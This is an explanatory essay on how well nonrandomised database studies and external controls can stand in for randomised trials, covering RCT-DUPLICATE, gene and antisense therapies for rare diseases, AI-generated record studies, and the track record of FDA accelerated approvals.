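*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, by Wang and Schneeweiss, describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a large test of this approach. Their team used three US insurance databases to emulate 32 trials, 30 of them already complete. Most tested drugs for diabetes, heart disease, blood clots or lung disease. The researchers matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes.

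Adjustment often made a large difference. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and related deaths was 0.87, a 13% reduction. In the insurance data, it was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

The team used several measures of agreement. One was whether the trial and the emulation led to the same conclusion about statistical significance. This included partial agreement, where both showed that a drug was no worse than its comparator but only the emulation suggested it was better. Another was whether the emulation's estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. A third divided the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

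z = (trial estimate − database estimate) / √(trial variance + database variance)

The results agreed on this measure if z was between −1.96 and 1.96. The researchers also split the trials into 16 they could imitate closely and 16 they could not.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
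| Same conclusion on significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Same conclusion on significance, full only | 56% | 75% | 38% |
| Estimate within the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference within limits | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The intraclass correlation, which also penalises consistent over- or underestimates, was 0.81 for all the trials.

The 88% for the closely emulated trials is about as good as repeating the trial, since with two identical trials of the same size, the second estimate would fall within the first one's confidence interval only about 83% of the time. However, the researchers devised the split between closely emulated trials and the rest afterwards, which may make the method look better than it is. The overall correlation is also fragile, as removing one or two possible outliers moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

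A single emulation can be inaccurate even when the correlation between emulations and trials is high. The emulations were not biased on average, but individual results differed widely from those of the trials. If a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80, its emulation could plausibly have given anything from about 0.54 to 1.17. Some of that range is due to chance in both the trials and the databases.

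Several of the failures had identifiable causes. SAVOR-TIMI found that a new diabetes drug neither raised nor lowered heart risk (hazard ratio 1.00), but the database study found a lower risk (0.81). The database study had no placebo group, so the researchers compared the new drug with a much cheaper old one. Patients who got the new drug were probably wealthier, and insurance claims contain little information about income.

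In other cases, the trial and the database study answered different questions. IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, found 15% fewer flare-ups on a three-drug inhaler than on a two-drug one, while the database study's emulation of it found 13% more. According to Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), 38% of the trial's patients were already on triple therapy when they joined. Some patients assigned to two drugs therefore had to stop taking one that was helping them, which the emulation could not reproduce.

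Researchers can look for hidden confounding by testing an outcome that the drug should not affect. In the emulation of TRITON-TIMI 38, which compared two drugs that prevent clots, patients on the newer drug had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia. An anti-clotting drug is unlikely to prevent pneumonia, so these patients were probably healthier to begin with. Of 35 such checks across the project, 83% gave the expected result.

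### Predicting trials before they finish

Someone who already knows a trial's result might adjust the analysis until it matches. Wang said in the Harvard Gazette article *Real-world answers for patients up against the clock* that this was a common criticism, and her team responded by predicting trial results that had not yet been reported.

By April 2026, the team had made predictions for seven such trials, and six had results. Four of the six predictions fell within the trial's confidence interval. The closest was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets, where the prediction was 0.85 and the result was 0.86. PRONOUNCE was a much easier test because it ended early with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any prediction would have fallen within it.

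The two failed predictions were for GRADE, a diabetes trial, and COBRRA-VTE, which compared two blood thinners. For COBRRA-VTE, the database study predicted a ratio of 0.67 and the trial found 0.44. The predicted direction was right, but the benefit was much larger than expected, even though the researchers had classed the database study as a close emulation of the trial.

Wang and Schneeweiss propose BenchExCal (benchmark, expand, calibrate), a method for testing a drug in a new disease. Researchers first emulate a completed trial of the drug in a patient database and measure how far their result is from the trial's. They then study the new disease in the same database and correct the result, assuming a similar error. This could suit repurposed drugs, which have usually had trials in the disease they were approved for.

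The correction assumes that the error will be about the same in both diseases, which nobody can test without a second trial. The correction can also depend on small choices in the analysis. When the team emulated SUSTAIN-6, a trial of injected semaglutide, one way of using propensity scores gave a scaled error of +0.10 and another gave −0.12, so the two corrections would shift the next result in opposite directions.

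### Why rare diseases are harder

Schneeweiss told the Harvard Gazette that record studies could help to answer questions for which "we'll never have" trials. Rare diseases are one example. But RCT-DUPLICATE tested the method only where it was most likely to work. The team chose trials whose main confounders and outcomes appeared in insurance claims, and it required the database study to have at least as much statistical power as the trial.

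Few rare-disease studies could meet these conditions. Forty patients are too few to match on 100 characteristics, because even five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, or about one patient for each. A propensity score combines the characteristics into a single number, but researchers also need data to estimate the score. A common rule of thumb is ten treated patients for each characteristic in the model, so 20 treated patients would allow for two characteristics.

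Many rare diseases also have no billing code of their own, so the patients are hard to find in insurance data. These data capture events that produce a hospital bill, such as a heart attack, but miss improvements that don't, such as a child with CLIFAHDD beginning to sit up. If there is no other treatment, researchers have to use untreated patients or a stand-in for placebo as the comparison group, which was one of the main sources of error even with large databases.

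Patient records can still help in judging an AI's suggestion for a rare disease if the suggested drug is widely used for another condition. Many people have taken aprepitant, so a database study could estimate how often children who took it for nausea had serious side effects. Those children took it for shorter periods than a child with CLIFAHDD might, but the study would include hundreds or thousands of patients instead of two or three.

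### Comparison groups from a registry

When every patient in a study takes the drug, researchers can compare them with an external control, a group of patients from outside the study. This group often comes from a natural history study, which records how a disease progresses without the treatment. In this setting, the propensity score is the probability that a patient with given characteristics belongs to the drug study rather than the control group.

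Older comparisons of this kind had a poor record. In 1982, Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared 50 randomised trials of six treatments with 56 studies of the same treatments that used earlier patients as controls. The new treatment did better than the control in 79% of the studies with historical controls and in 20% of the randomised trials. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of study, but the historical controls did worse than the randomised ones. Adjusting for known risk factors, where possible, made little difference.

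If the randomised trials were right, at most about a quarter of the favourable results from studies with historical controls were right (20/79). The true share may be higher, because small randomised trials miss some treatments that work.

Modern methods seem to do better on average. In a 2024 Cochrane review, Ingrid Toews and colleagues found that pooled results from randomised trials and observational studies differed by about 8%. But we can't use that average to judge how far to trust one external control, because it covers observational studies of every kind, most of them far larger than a rare-disease study, and because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

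### AMT-130 for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited condition in which a faulty protein, huntingtin, gradually damages the brain. The biotech company uniQure developed AMT-130, a gene therapy meant to reduce production of the protein. Surgeons inject it deep into the brain in a single operation. uniQure (2025) compared 12 patients who had received the high dose three years earlier with 940 matched patients from Enroll-HD, a registry of people with the disease.

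The main outcome was a score that combines movement, thinking and daily functioning. It fell by 0.38 points in treated patients and by 1.52 in the registry patients:

slowing = 1 − 0.38/1.52 = 75%

The p-value was 0.003. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 treated patients, so the 940 controls make the study sound larger than it was.

In December 2024, uniQure announced that the FDA had agreed that a comparison with registry patients could be the main basis for an early-approval application. By June 2025 the company and the agency had also agreed on key parts of the statistical plan, according to BioSpace's *UniQure ‘Exceeds Expectations’ in Much-Anticipated 3-Year Huntington’s Readout*. But in November 2025, after the three-year results, the FDA told uniQure that the data were insufficient. In early 2026 it recommended a new randomised trial in which the control group would have sham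 (imitation) surgery.

An unnamed senior FDA official explained the decision to reporters in March and called AMT-130 a "failed product". According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington’s Disease Therapy* (2026), the agency argued that Huntington's varies between patients and that its rating scales are partly subjective. Hope that the treatment worked could affect the ratings of patients who have had brain surgery, but not those of untreated patients in a registry.

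The official also pointed out that the study's randomized and registry comparisons gave contradictory results at 12 months. In the US part of the study, researchers randomly assigned 26 patients to AMT-130 or a sham procedure and found no benefit over sham, while the comparison with registry patients showed a benefit.

uniQure objected that the FDA had changed its requirements after agreeing to them in writing, which the official denied. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* adds that the sham comparison was very small and that its purpose was to assess safety. If registry patients lose about half a point a year, a 75% slowing would amount to less than 0.4 points after 12 months. Sixteen treated patients and ten controls could easily miss that. But this does not explain why the registry comparison found a benefit so early. Expectation, differences between the groups and chance are all possible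 reasons.

HDBuzz also describes the ethical objection to a sham trial. Patients in the control group would have an invasive procedure with no possible benefit and could not take other experimental drugs for several years. The official said the sham would require only anaesthesia and one to three nicks in the scalp, with no hole in the skull.

In June 2026 the FDA changed its position again and accepted the three-year analysis as the main basis for an application, according to uniQure (2026). Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who had led the FDA's centre for gene therapies, had left by then. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) reports that some analysts saw the decision as a sign of more flexible leadership. The application still relied on data from the same 12 patients, which the agency had rejected in March.

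The four-year results arrived in September, after uniQure had applied. uniQure (2026) compared the 12 high-dose patients with an updated set of registry patients and found that the treated patients declined 44% more slowly, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.144). When the company changed only the comparison group, using the earlier set of registry patients, the same 12 patients declined 54% more slowly and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041).

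uniQure argues that the updated controls make the drug look worse than it is. By four years, 53% of their data were missing, and the patients who dropped out had been declining faster than those who stayed. This is a reasonable objection, but the company made the second comparison after seeing the first. A separate measure of daily functioning showed 61% slower decline even with the updated controls. At three years, results from 15 high-dose patients showed 80% slower decline on the main score.

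The best evidence for the drug may be the difference between doses. After four years, high-dose patients had lost 0.91 points on the main score and low-dose patients had lost 1.94. Both groups had surgery and reason to hope for a benefit, so expectation is a less likely explanation for the difference. However, the low-dose patients also lost more than the registry patients who served as controls for the high-dose group, who lost 1.61 points. Part of the difference between doses may therefore reflect unusually poor results among the 12 low-dose patients.

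The FDA has accepted the application and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026). It tentatively plans to consult a committee of outside experts first. uniQure would have to run a confirmatory trial of about 200 patients, two-thirds of whom would receive AMT-130 and the rest standard care. This trial would deal with most of the confounding. But patients receiving standard care would know they had not had brain surgery, and the main outcome is a rating of daily functioning, so expectations could still affect the result.

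About 75,000 people in the US, the European Union and the UK have Huntington's disease, so a large trial is possible. For an ultra-rare disease, a comparison with a registry might be the only one ever made. Such comparisons may matter even more under the FDA's plausible mechanism framework, a route to approval for treatments tailored to very few patients.

### Adrabetadex for Niemann-Pick disease type C

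On 17 November 2026, the FDA approved adrabetadex for a severe form of Niemann-Pick disease type C in patients whose neurological symptoms began before the age of six. The disease causes cholesterol and other fats to build up in cells, especially in the brain. FDA (2026) compared 36 treated patients from three clinical studies and an expanded access programme, which provides drugs outside trials, with a matched external control group. Treated patients had a 55% lower risk of death and a median survival of 8.5 years, compared with 4.9 years for the controls.

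Earlier studies of adrabetadex had shown that an external control and a randomised trial can give different results. In 2017, researchers reported that 14 patients who received the drug every month worsened by 1.22 points a year on a severity scale, compared with 2.92 points for 21 untreated patients. A trial then randomly assigned 56 patients to the drug or a sham procedure. In 2018 its sponsor, Mallinckrodt, announced that the drug had done no better than the sham after a year. Neither group had declined as much as expected. Mallinckrodt later gave up on the drug, and another company took it over.

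The new evidence does not directly contradict that trial. A year is short for measuring survival, and the trial included patients with later symptoms, who tend to decline more slowly. A drug could extend the lives of the most severely affected children without visibly affecting the average patient within 12 months. Hope is also much less likely to affect a date of death than a rating of symptoms.

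But the approval rests on a narrower group of patients and a different outcome than the failed trial did, and researchers who try enough combinations of group and outcome will eventually find one that looks good by chance. The treated children also had to be well enough for a spinal injection every two weeks, and families who could manage this may have obtained better care in other ways. Immortal time could also bias the comparison unless each control was alive and at a similar stage of the disease when follow-up began.

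One way to judge such a result is to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain it. The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding call this the E-value:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

R is the risk ratio, written so that it is greater than 1. When most patients eventually die, a 55% lower death rate corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.7, which gives an E-value of about 2.9. A hidden difference could explain the whole effect only if it had a risk ratio of about 2.9 with both treatment and death. The quality of a child's care might have an effect that large, but that would be surprising. With only 36 treated patients, a weaker confounder combined with chance could also explain the result.

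The approval seems defensible for a fatal disease in very young children, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the 55% figure suggests. The drug can also damage hearing, so treatment carries a risk even if the benefit is small.

### Record studies on demand

Most record studies take months, but a doctor deciding how to treat one patient needs an answer much sooner. In 2011, Jennifer Frankovich and her colleagues at Stanford showed that a search of patient records could provide one in less than four hours. They were treating a 13-year-old girl with lupus who seemed to be at risk of a blood clot. They found no good studies, so they searched their hospital's records for children with lupus. Ten of 98 had developed clots, and the risk was higher in children with complications like the girl's. The doctors gave her a blood thinner, and she had no clot and no bleeding, but they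 acknowledged that they might never know whether they had made the right decision.

AI systems can now do much of this work. A doctor types a question, and the software defines the patients and treatments, searches millions of records, matches the groups and writes a report. In a 2025 study, Yen Low and colleagues tested one such system, ChatRWD. Nine doctors judged how ChatRWD and four other AI systems answered 50 clinical questions. They rated 58% of ChatRWD's answers as relevant and based on evidence, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence, which searches published papers, and 2% to 10% for three general-purpose chatbots. Several of the researchers worked for Atropos Health, the company that makes ChatRWD.

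Newer systems would probably score higher, since these models date from 2024. But the doctors judged whether an answer was useful and well supported, and a study can be both and still get a drug's effect wrong. A better test would be having the software predict the results of unpublished trials, as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did. Those researchers spent far longer on each question and chose the trials that best suited their data, yet their estimates still fell outside the trial's confidence interval about a third of the time.

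Speed also makes it easy to keep asking until the answer is favourable. If a drug does nothing and a doctor checks 20 independent outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. The software could reduce this risk by recording every question and showing how many the doctor has asked.

For an ultra-rare disease, the safest answer is often that there are too few patients for a reliable estimate. Even a large hospital network may have treated only one child with CLIFAHDD, or none. A system that widened the search to all children with developmental delay would produce a more precise estimate, but for a different group of patients.

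### When AI advice shapes the records

Studies of patient records become harder to interpret once doctors act on AI advice. Suppose doctors are considering a useless drug for 100 patients with mild disease, of whom 60% will improve anyway, and 100 with severe disease, of whom 20% will. The AI recommends the drug for patients it predicts will do well, and doctors follow the advice, so 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones take the drug. Of the 100 treated patients, 52 improve, compared with 28 of the 100 untreated, which makes the drug appear to nearly double the chance of improvement.

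Researchers could correct this by comparing patients whose disease was similarly severe, if the records show severity. But an AI may infer severity from thousands of details in a patient's notes that no researcher thought to include in the comparison. If developers then train the next version on these records, it will learn that the drug works and recommend it more often.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If an AI predicts that a child will not respond to a drug, her doctors may stop the drug early, and her records will then show no response. In 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a prediction model can harm patients in this way and still appear accurate after doctors start using it. The problem is worse if the same AI drafts the clinic notes, because it then helps write the record of whether its advice worked.

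RCT-DUPLICATE's 32 trial emulations used insurance data that ended in 2019. Their agreement with the trials does not show that record studies will remain as accurate when AI advice influences many prescriptions.

A hospital can reduce the problem by recording each recommendation, whether the doctor followed it, its score and the version of the AI that produced it. Researchers can then compare treated and untreated patients who had the same score. This comparison fails if doctors nearly always follow the advice, because almost no patients with high scores will be untreated.

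The hospital could preserve a fair comparison by hiding the AI's suggestion for a random one in five patients. Researchers would then take all patients for whom the AI recommended the drug and compare those whose doctors saw the recommendation with those whose doctors did not. The difference would understate the drug's effect, because some doctors would ignore the advice and others would choose the drug without it, but the AI's selection of patients would no longer distort the result. Hiding an untested suggestion may not disadvantage patients. Someone who does not know the AI's advice should assess the outcomes.

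## Accepting a treatment early and confirming it later

A hospital that hides an AI's suggestion from one patient in five could wait years for a clear result, and some patients cannot wait that long. Drug regulators face the same problem and sometimes accept a treatment early, based on its mechanism, a small study or a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a protein level, used in place of how patients feel, function or survive. In return, the company must keep studying the treatment, and the regulator can withdraw it if it fails.

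The best-known example of this approach is accelerated approval in the US. The FDA created it in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, and Congress wrote it into law in 2012, according to BioSpace's *Busy FDA Gives Rare Disease Sector Complementary Pathways Unanswered Questions*. A company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

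### What surrogate endpoints can miss

Surrogates work well in HIV medicine. Drug combinations that suppress the virus in the blood also keep people alive, so doctors can judge a new combination within months by measuring the virus.

Surrogate measures failed badly in heart medicine. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress those beats. Researchers in a trial called CAST then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. Sixty-three patients died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they also triggered fatal heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats could not predict.

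A surrogate can also improve too late to help. In Angelman syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, brain cells lack a protein called UBE3A. *Antisense Oligonucleotides in Genetic Epilepsies and Developmental and Epileptic Encephalopathies*, a 2026 review, describes mice in which researchers restored the protein and a normal form of brain-cell signalling, but too late for several behaviours to recover. Measuring only the protein would have made the treatment look successful.

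### The plausible mechanism framework

Some treatments are so specific to one patient's mutation that they cannot be tested in a conventional trial. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, a non-binding draft from February 2026, describes how developers could gather enough evidence for approval. It deals mainly with gene editing and with drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Akin Gump's *HHS Kicks Off Rare Disease Week With FDA Release of Draft Guidance* lists the framework's five elements.

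The developer first identifies the abnormality that causes the disease. Knowing which gene is mutated may not be enough. Some mutations in SCN2A, a gene for a sodium channel in nerve cells, make the channel too active, and others make it too weak. A drug that reduces the channel's activity could therefore help one child and harm another with a different mutation in the same gene.

The treatment must then act on that cause or on a closely connected step. Many drugs that an AI finds would not qualify. Adalimumab for Castleman disease would not, because nobody knows what causes the form of the disease it was used to treat. Clonazepam for DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome comes closer to qualifying, because in skin cells it raised levels of the protein that these patients lack.

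Next, the developer has to confirm that the treatment reached its target. A biopsy might show that cells now carry the corrected gene, or a blood test might show that a missing enzyme has returned. A positive result rules out one reason for failure, but the Angelman mice show that a treatment can reach its target without helping.

The fourth element is good data on how the disease progresses in untreated patients. If doctors know this well enough, they can compare the patient's condition before and after treatment, and the FDA may accept that as the main study. This comparison has the weaknesses of any external control, which the FDA and uniQure argued over in the case of AMT-130. It is even harder for a mutation found in a single child, because the nearest comparison is with children who have other mutations in the same gene and perhaps a milder disease.

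Finally, the patient has to improve. A change in a biomarker counts as improvement only if researchers have already established that it predicts a benefit. AJMC (2026) adds that the results must be strong enough to rule out chance. In one child, a fall from hundreds of seizures a month to ten could meet that standard, but a small rise in a developmental score could not.

The legal standard for approval has not changed. The FDA still requires at least one adequate and well-controlled study, along with confirmatory evidence, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. But the first study in humans can now be the main evidence, without a series of larger studies after it. According to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, that first study must still be well controlled, and patients must still give informed consent.

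Experts disagree about which diseases the framework should cover. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for treatments that suit one patient or a few. The draft requires developers to justify why a randomised trial is not feasible. But Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre when the draft came out, said the framework could apply to common diseases too. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe worry, with good reason, that this would lower the FDA's standards. A common disease has enough patients for a trial, and leucovorin's plausible mechanism in autism did not make up for the lack of a reliable trial.

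In October, the FDA went further for gene editing with *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a draft guidance on approving such treatments and managing them afterwards. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, the draft covers products with several variants that a developer tests under a single application. A team could then treat several children with versions of one editor, each adapted to a different mutation, and learn from every case.

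Evidence of harm can also carry over between related treatments. In June 2025, the FDA gave a special designation to a virus that Sarepta uses to deliver its gene therapies, which would have let the company reuse some of its data in later applications. The FDA revoked the designation weeks later, citing three patient deaths linked to the technology, according to BioSpace.

### Where the Rare Disease Framework Initiative stands

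On 14 October 2026, the FDA launched a broader effort called the Rare Disease Framework Initiative. FDA (2026) says it will match evidence requirements to each disease, its patients and the type of product. Seventy-five members of the rare-disease community gave feedback at a public meeting on 28 October, according to FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026).

The initiative has not yet created a new route to approval. MichBio's *FDA's Rare Disease Framework* reports that public comments are due by 11 December and that the details are still being developed. The FDA's priorities include setting clearer expectations about evidence, involving patients earlier, using outside experts more and making reviews more consistent.

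Consistency from the FDA may matter most to companies and patients. Ropes & Gray points out that the FDA has recently turned down several rare-disease treatments supported by the kind of evidence its new guidance describes. Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' group, accepts flexibility in how companies produce evidence but says they must still show that a drug works. It wants the FDA to explain publicly whenever the agency departs from an agreement with a company about a trial's design.

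### Treatments made for one child

Milasen was the first well-known drug designed for a single patient, Mila Makovec. She had a form of Batten disease, a fatal condition in which brain cells die. Extra DNA in one of her genes made her cells assemble the gene's instructions wrongly. Timothy Yu's team at Boston Children's Hospital designed milasen, an antisense oligonucleotide (a short synthetic strand that binds to RNA), to cover the faulty site.

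The strand corrected the instructions in Mila's cells, and she began treatment in 2018. Recordings of her brain activity showed that her seizures became less than half as frequent and, on average, less than half as long. She spent over 80% less of the recording time in seizures. But she died about three years later, according to *Antisense oligonucleotides and their applications in rare neurological diseases*. Researchers could correctly predict from the mechanism that the drug could repair the instructions, but not whether the repair would come in time to save her brain. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether the drug slowed the disease at all.

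KJ Muldoon's treatment, which helped inspire the plausible mechanism framework, has gone better so far. KJ, born in August 2024, could not make enough of a liver enzyme called CPS1, which helps clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the severe form of this deficiency die early in life. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene editor to correct one of his mutations and gave him the first of three doses in February 2025. Over the next seven weeks, he was able to eat more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of a medicine that removes nitrogen. He went home in June.

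Babies do not normally outgrow a severe CPS1 deficiency, and hope does not change blood ammonia levels, so the gene editor is the most likely explanation for KJ's improvement. Because a liver biopsy would have put him at risk, the doctors did not take one and could not measure how many of his cells carried the correction. He also still needed medicine. The mechanism gave good reason to expect an improvement, but only long follow-up can show how large and lasting it is.

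A custom drug for KCNT1 epilepsy had a much worse result. Mutations in KCNT1 can make a potassium channel overactive, and half of the children with the disease die by age three, according to Global Genes. In *Antisense oligonucleotide therapy for KCNT1 encephalopathy*, Burbano, Li and colleagues (2022) gave mice with such a mutation one injection of an antisense strand that reduces the amount of the channel. The mice had fewer seizures and lived longer.

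Yu's team made a similar drug, valeriasen, for a girl called Valeria Schenkel. *Preparing for Patient-Customized N-of-1 Antisense Oligonucleotide Therapy to Treat Rare Diseases* describes how they tested it in her cells and in animal safety studies that took 8–10 weeks, and began treatment in 2020. A second girl with the same mutation also received it. Both girls had fewer and milder seizures, but both developed enlarged fluid spaces in the brain or hydrocephalus, a dangerous build-up of fluid. Valeria died about a year after she started treatment. The second girl needed surgery to drain the fluid, and her doctors later resumed treatment at a lower dose while monitoring her brain with scans and pressure measurements.

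The researchers attributed the fluid build-up in the brain (hydrocephalus) to the drug, though they do not know how the drug caused it. Hydrocephalus has also occurred in patients who received other antisense drugs by spinal injection, so the cause may have little to do with KCNT1. Two cases in two patients give a 95% confidence interval for the risk of 16% to 100%, and even a 16% risk would be serious. The mouse experiment correctly predicted the drug's effect on seizures, but neither it nor the safety studies gave any sign of the hydrocephalus.

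The size of a benefit is also hard to predict from a mechanism. *Individualized antisense oligonucleotides for SCN2A-related developmental epileptic encephalopathy*, by Kim-McManus and colleagues, describes two boys with overactive SCN2A channels who each received a drug designed for him. One boy's seizures fell by 90% and the other's by 26%. Neither had serious side effects from the drug. Both were growing up and changing other medicines at the same time, so the falls, especially the smaller one, could have another explanation.

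Controlled trials are sometimes possible even with few patients. In April 2026, the developer of elsunersen, another drug that reduces SCN2A, announced a 24-week trial in which nine children received either the drug or a sham procedure. Seizures fell 77% further with the drug than with the sham procedure (95% confidence interval 33% to 92%). Nine children were enough because seizures are frequent and the effect was large. A developer who says that randomisation is impossible should have to explain why a trial like this would not work.

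Controlled trials can also fail to confirm promising early results. Apazunersen is an antisense drug for Angelman syndrome that switches on a silent copy of the UBE3A gene. In uncontrolled early studies, children seemed to develop better on it. In September 2026, Ultragenyx reported that a sham-controlled trial had found no significant benefit on its main measure of thinking skills or on a broader measure of development. The 2026 review of antisense drugs suggests several possible reasons, including treatment that began too late and doses that were too low. A different drug with the same target might still work.

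### How often early approvals hold up

Most of the evidence on accelerated approval comes from cancer, where it is common. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published a study that included 46 uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

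But confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). At least nine uses therefore received regular approval without that evidence. Many conversions relied on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows. The 43% is therefore more relevant than the 63% to a patient who wants to know whether an early approval is likely to help her live longer or better.

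For other diseases, the main problem may be that the confirmatory trial is never finished. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 were past their original deadline.

Even when a treatment works, the benefit is usually smaller than the first results suggested. In 2012, Tiago Pereira, Ralph Horwitz and John Ioannidis examined more than 85,000 comparisons of treatments from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of trials. They looked for very large effects, meaning an odds ratio of at least 5 or at most 0.2. Trials that found such effects were usually small. Those that were the first on their topic had a median of 18 events, such as recoveries or deaths. When the researchers added the results of other trials, 90% of the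 very large effects from first trials shrank, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20.

If 20% of untreated patients would recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 75% of treated patients would, and an odds ratio of 4.20 means that 51% would. An increase from 20% to 51% is still an excellent result. But of the 500 sampled topics with a very large effect, only 46 kept a very large and highly significant effect after the researchers added the other trials, and none of these concerned deaths.

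The effects shrink partly because small trials attract attention only when they overestimate the benefit. Suppose a drug truly improves a score by 2 points, and a small trial measures the effect with a standard error of 2. The result is statistically significant only if the estimate is at least 3.92 points. About one in six such trials will reach that threshold, and those that do will report an average benefit of about 5 points, two and a half times the true benefit. A trial with 16 times as many patients has a standard error of 0.5. Nearly all trials of that size will be statistically significant, and their average estimate will be close to 2.

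### Relyvrio and the Duchenne drugs

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years. In the CENTAUR trial, 137 patients took either a placebo or Relyvrio, a combination of two compounds meant to protect nerve cells. After 24 weeks, patients on the drug scored 2.3 points higher on a 48-point scale of daily functioning (p = 0.03). Extended follow-up suggested they also lived several months longer.

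This was weaker evidence than it sounds. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a formula in 2001 for the most that a p-value can usually raise the odds that an effect is real:

largest increase in odds = 1 / (−e × p-value × ln(p-value))

Here e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For a p-value of 0.03, the result is about 3.5. If one ALS drug in ten works, the odds before the trial are 1 to 9, and CENTAUR could raise them to at most 3.5 to 9, or a 28% chance that the drug works.

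The FDA gave Relyvrio regular approval in September 2022. No rule required a confirmatory trial, but a larger trial called PHOENIX was already under way. The drug's maker, Amylyx, had told the FDA's advisers that it would withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed. In March 2024, after 48 weeks of treatment in 664 patients, PHOENIX showed no significant benefit (p = 0.67). Amylyx announced the withdrawal within a month.

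Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, because their mutations make the cell misread the rest of the gene. Exon-skipping drugs make the cell leave out one section of the instructions so that it can produce a shortened protein. The FDA gave the first of these drugs, eteplirsen, accelerated approval in 2016. In one study, boys' dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal amount before treatment to 0.44% after 48 weeks. FDA reviewers doubted that such a small rise would help, but Janet Woodcock, then head of the agency's drug centre, overruled them. European regulators refused to authorise the drug.

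Sarepta, which makes eteplirsen, then won accelerated approval for golodirsen in 2019 and casimersen in 2021, again because of small rises in dystrophin. The confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, compared these two drugs with placebo in 225 boys over 96 weeks. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main endpoint, the speed at which boys climbed four steps. The difference was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.31). Sarepta said the pandemic had disrupted the trial and that it would ask the FDA to convert both approvals to regular ones.

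The disruption may have hidden a real benefit. But by then golodirsen had been on sale for almost six years, and the trial meant to confirm its benefit had not done so. The drugs raised dystrophin, as expected from their mechanism, but nobody had established how much dystrophin a boy needs.

### Why withdrawal is slow

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long withdrawal can take when a company resists. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, mainly because of a trial in 463 women. The confirmatory trial in 1,708 women, published in 2019, found that the drug made almost no difference. Among women who received it, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. The FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and ordered the withdrawal in April 2023, four years after the trial results.

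Part of the delay was legal, because a company can contest a withdrawal and earns money from the drug while it does so. Early approval also makes the confirmatory trial harder to run, since few patients will risk a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Makena's confirmatory trial recruited about three-quarters of its participants outside the US. The drug's defenders could then dismiss the result by arguing that American women had a higher risk.

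A failed trial rarely proves that a drug helps nobody. Doctors remember patients who did well, and families with no other treatment may see withdrawing the drug as taking away their only chance. In rare diseases, the confirmatory trial may also be too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

In December 2022, Congress tried to speed up the process by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report on their progress about every six months and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. These powers are useful only if the FDA is willing to use them when patients object.

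### The case for early access

Patients have strong reasons to want treatment before the proof is complete. A child who is likely to die within two years cannot wait for a three-year trial to finish. A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect criticism, but few people notice the patients who die while a good drug waits for approval. Many people with a fatal disease would accept risks that a healthy official would not, and they have a better claim to make that choice. MichBio cautions, however, that a patient's willingness to accept risk does not show that a drug works.

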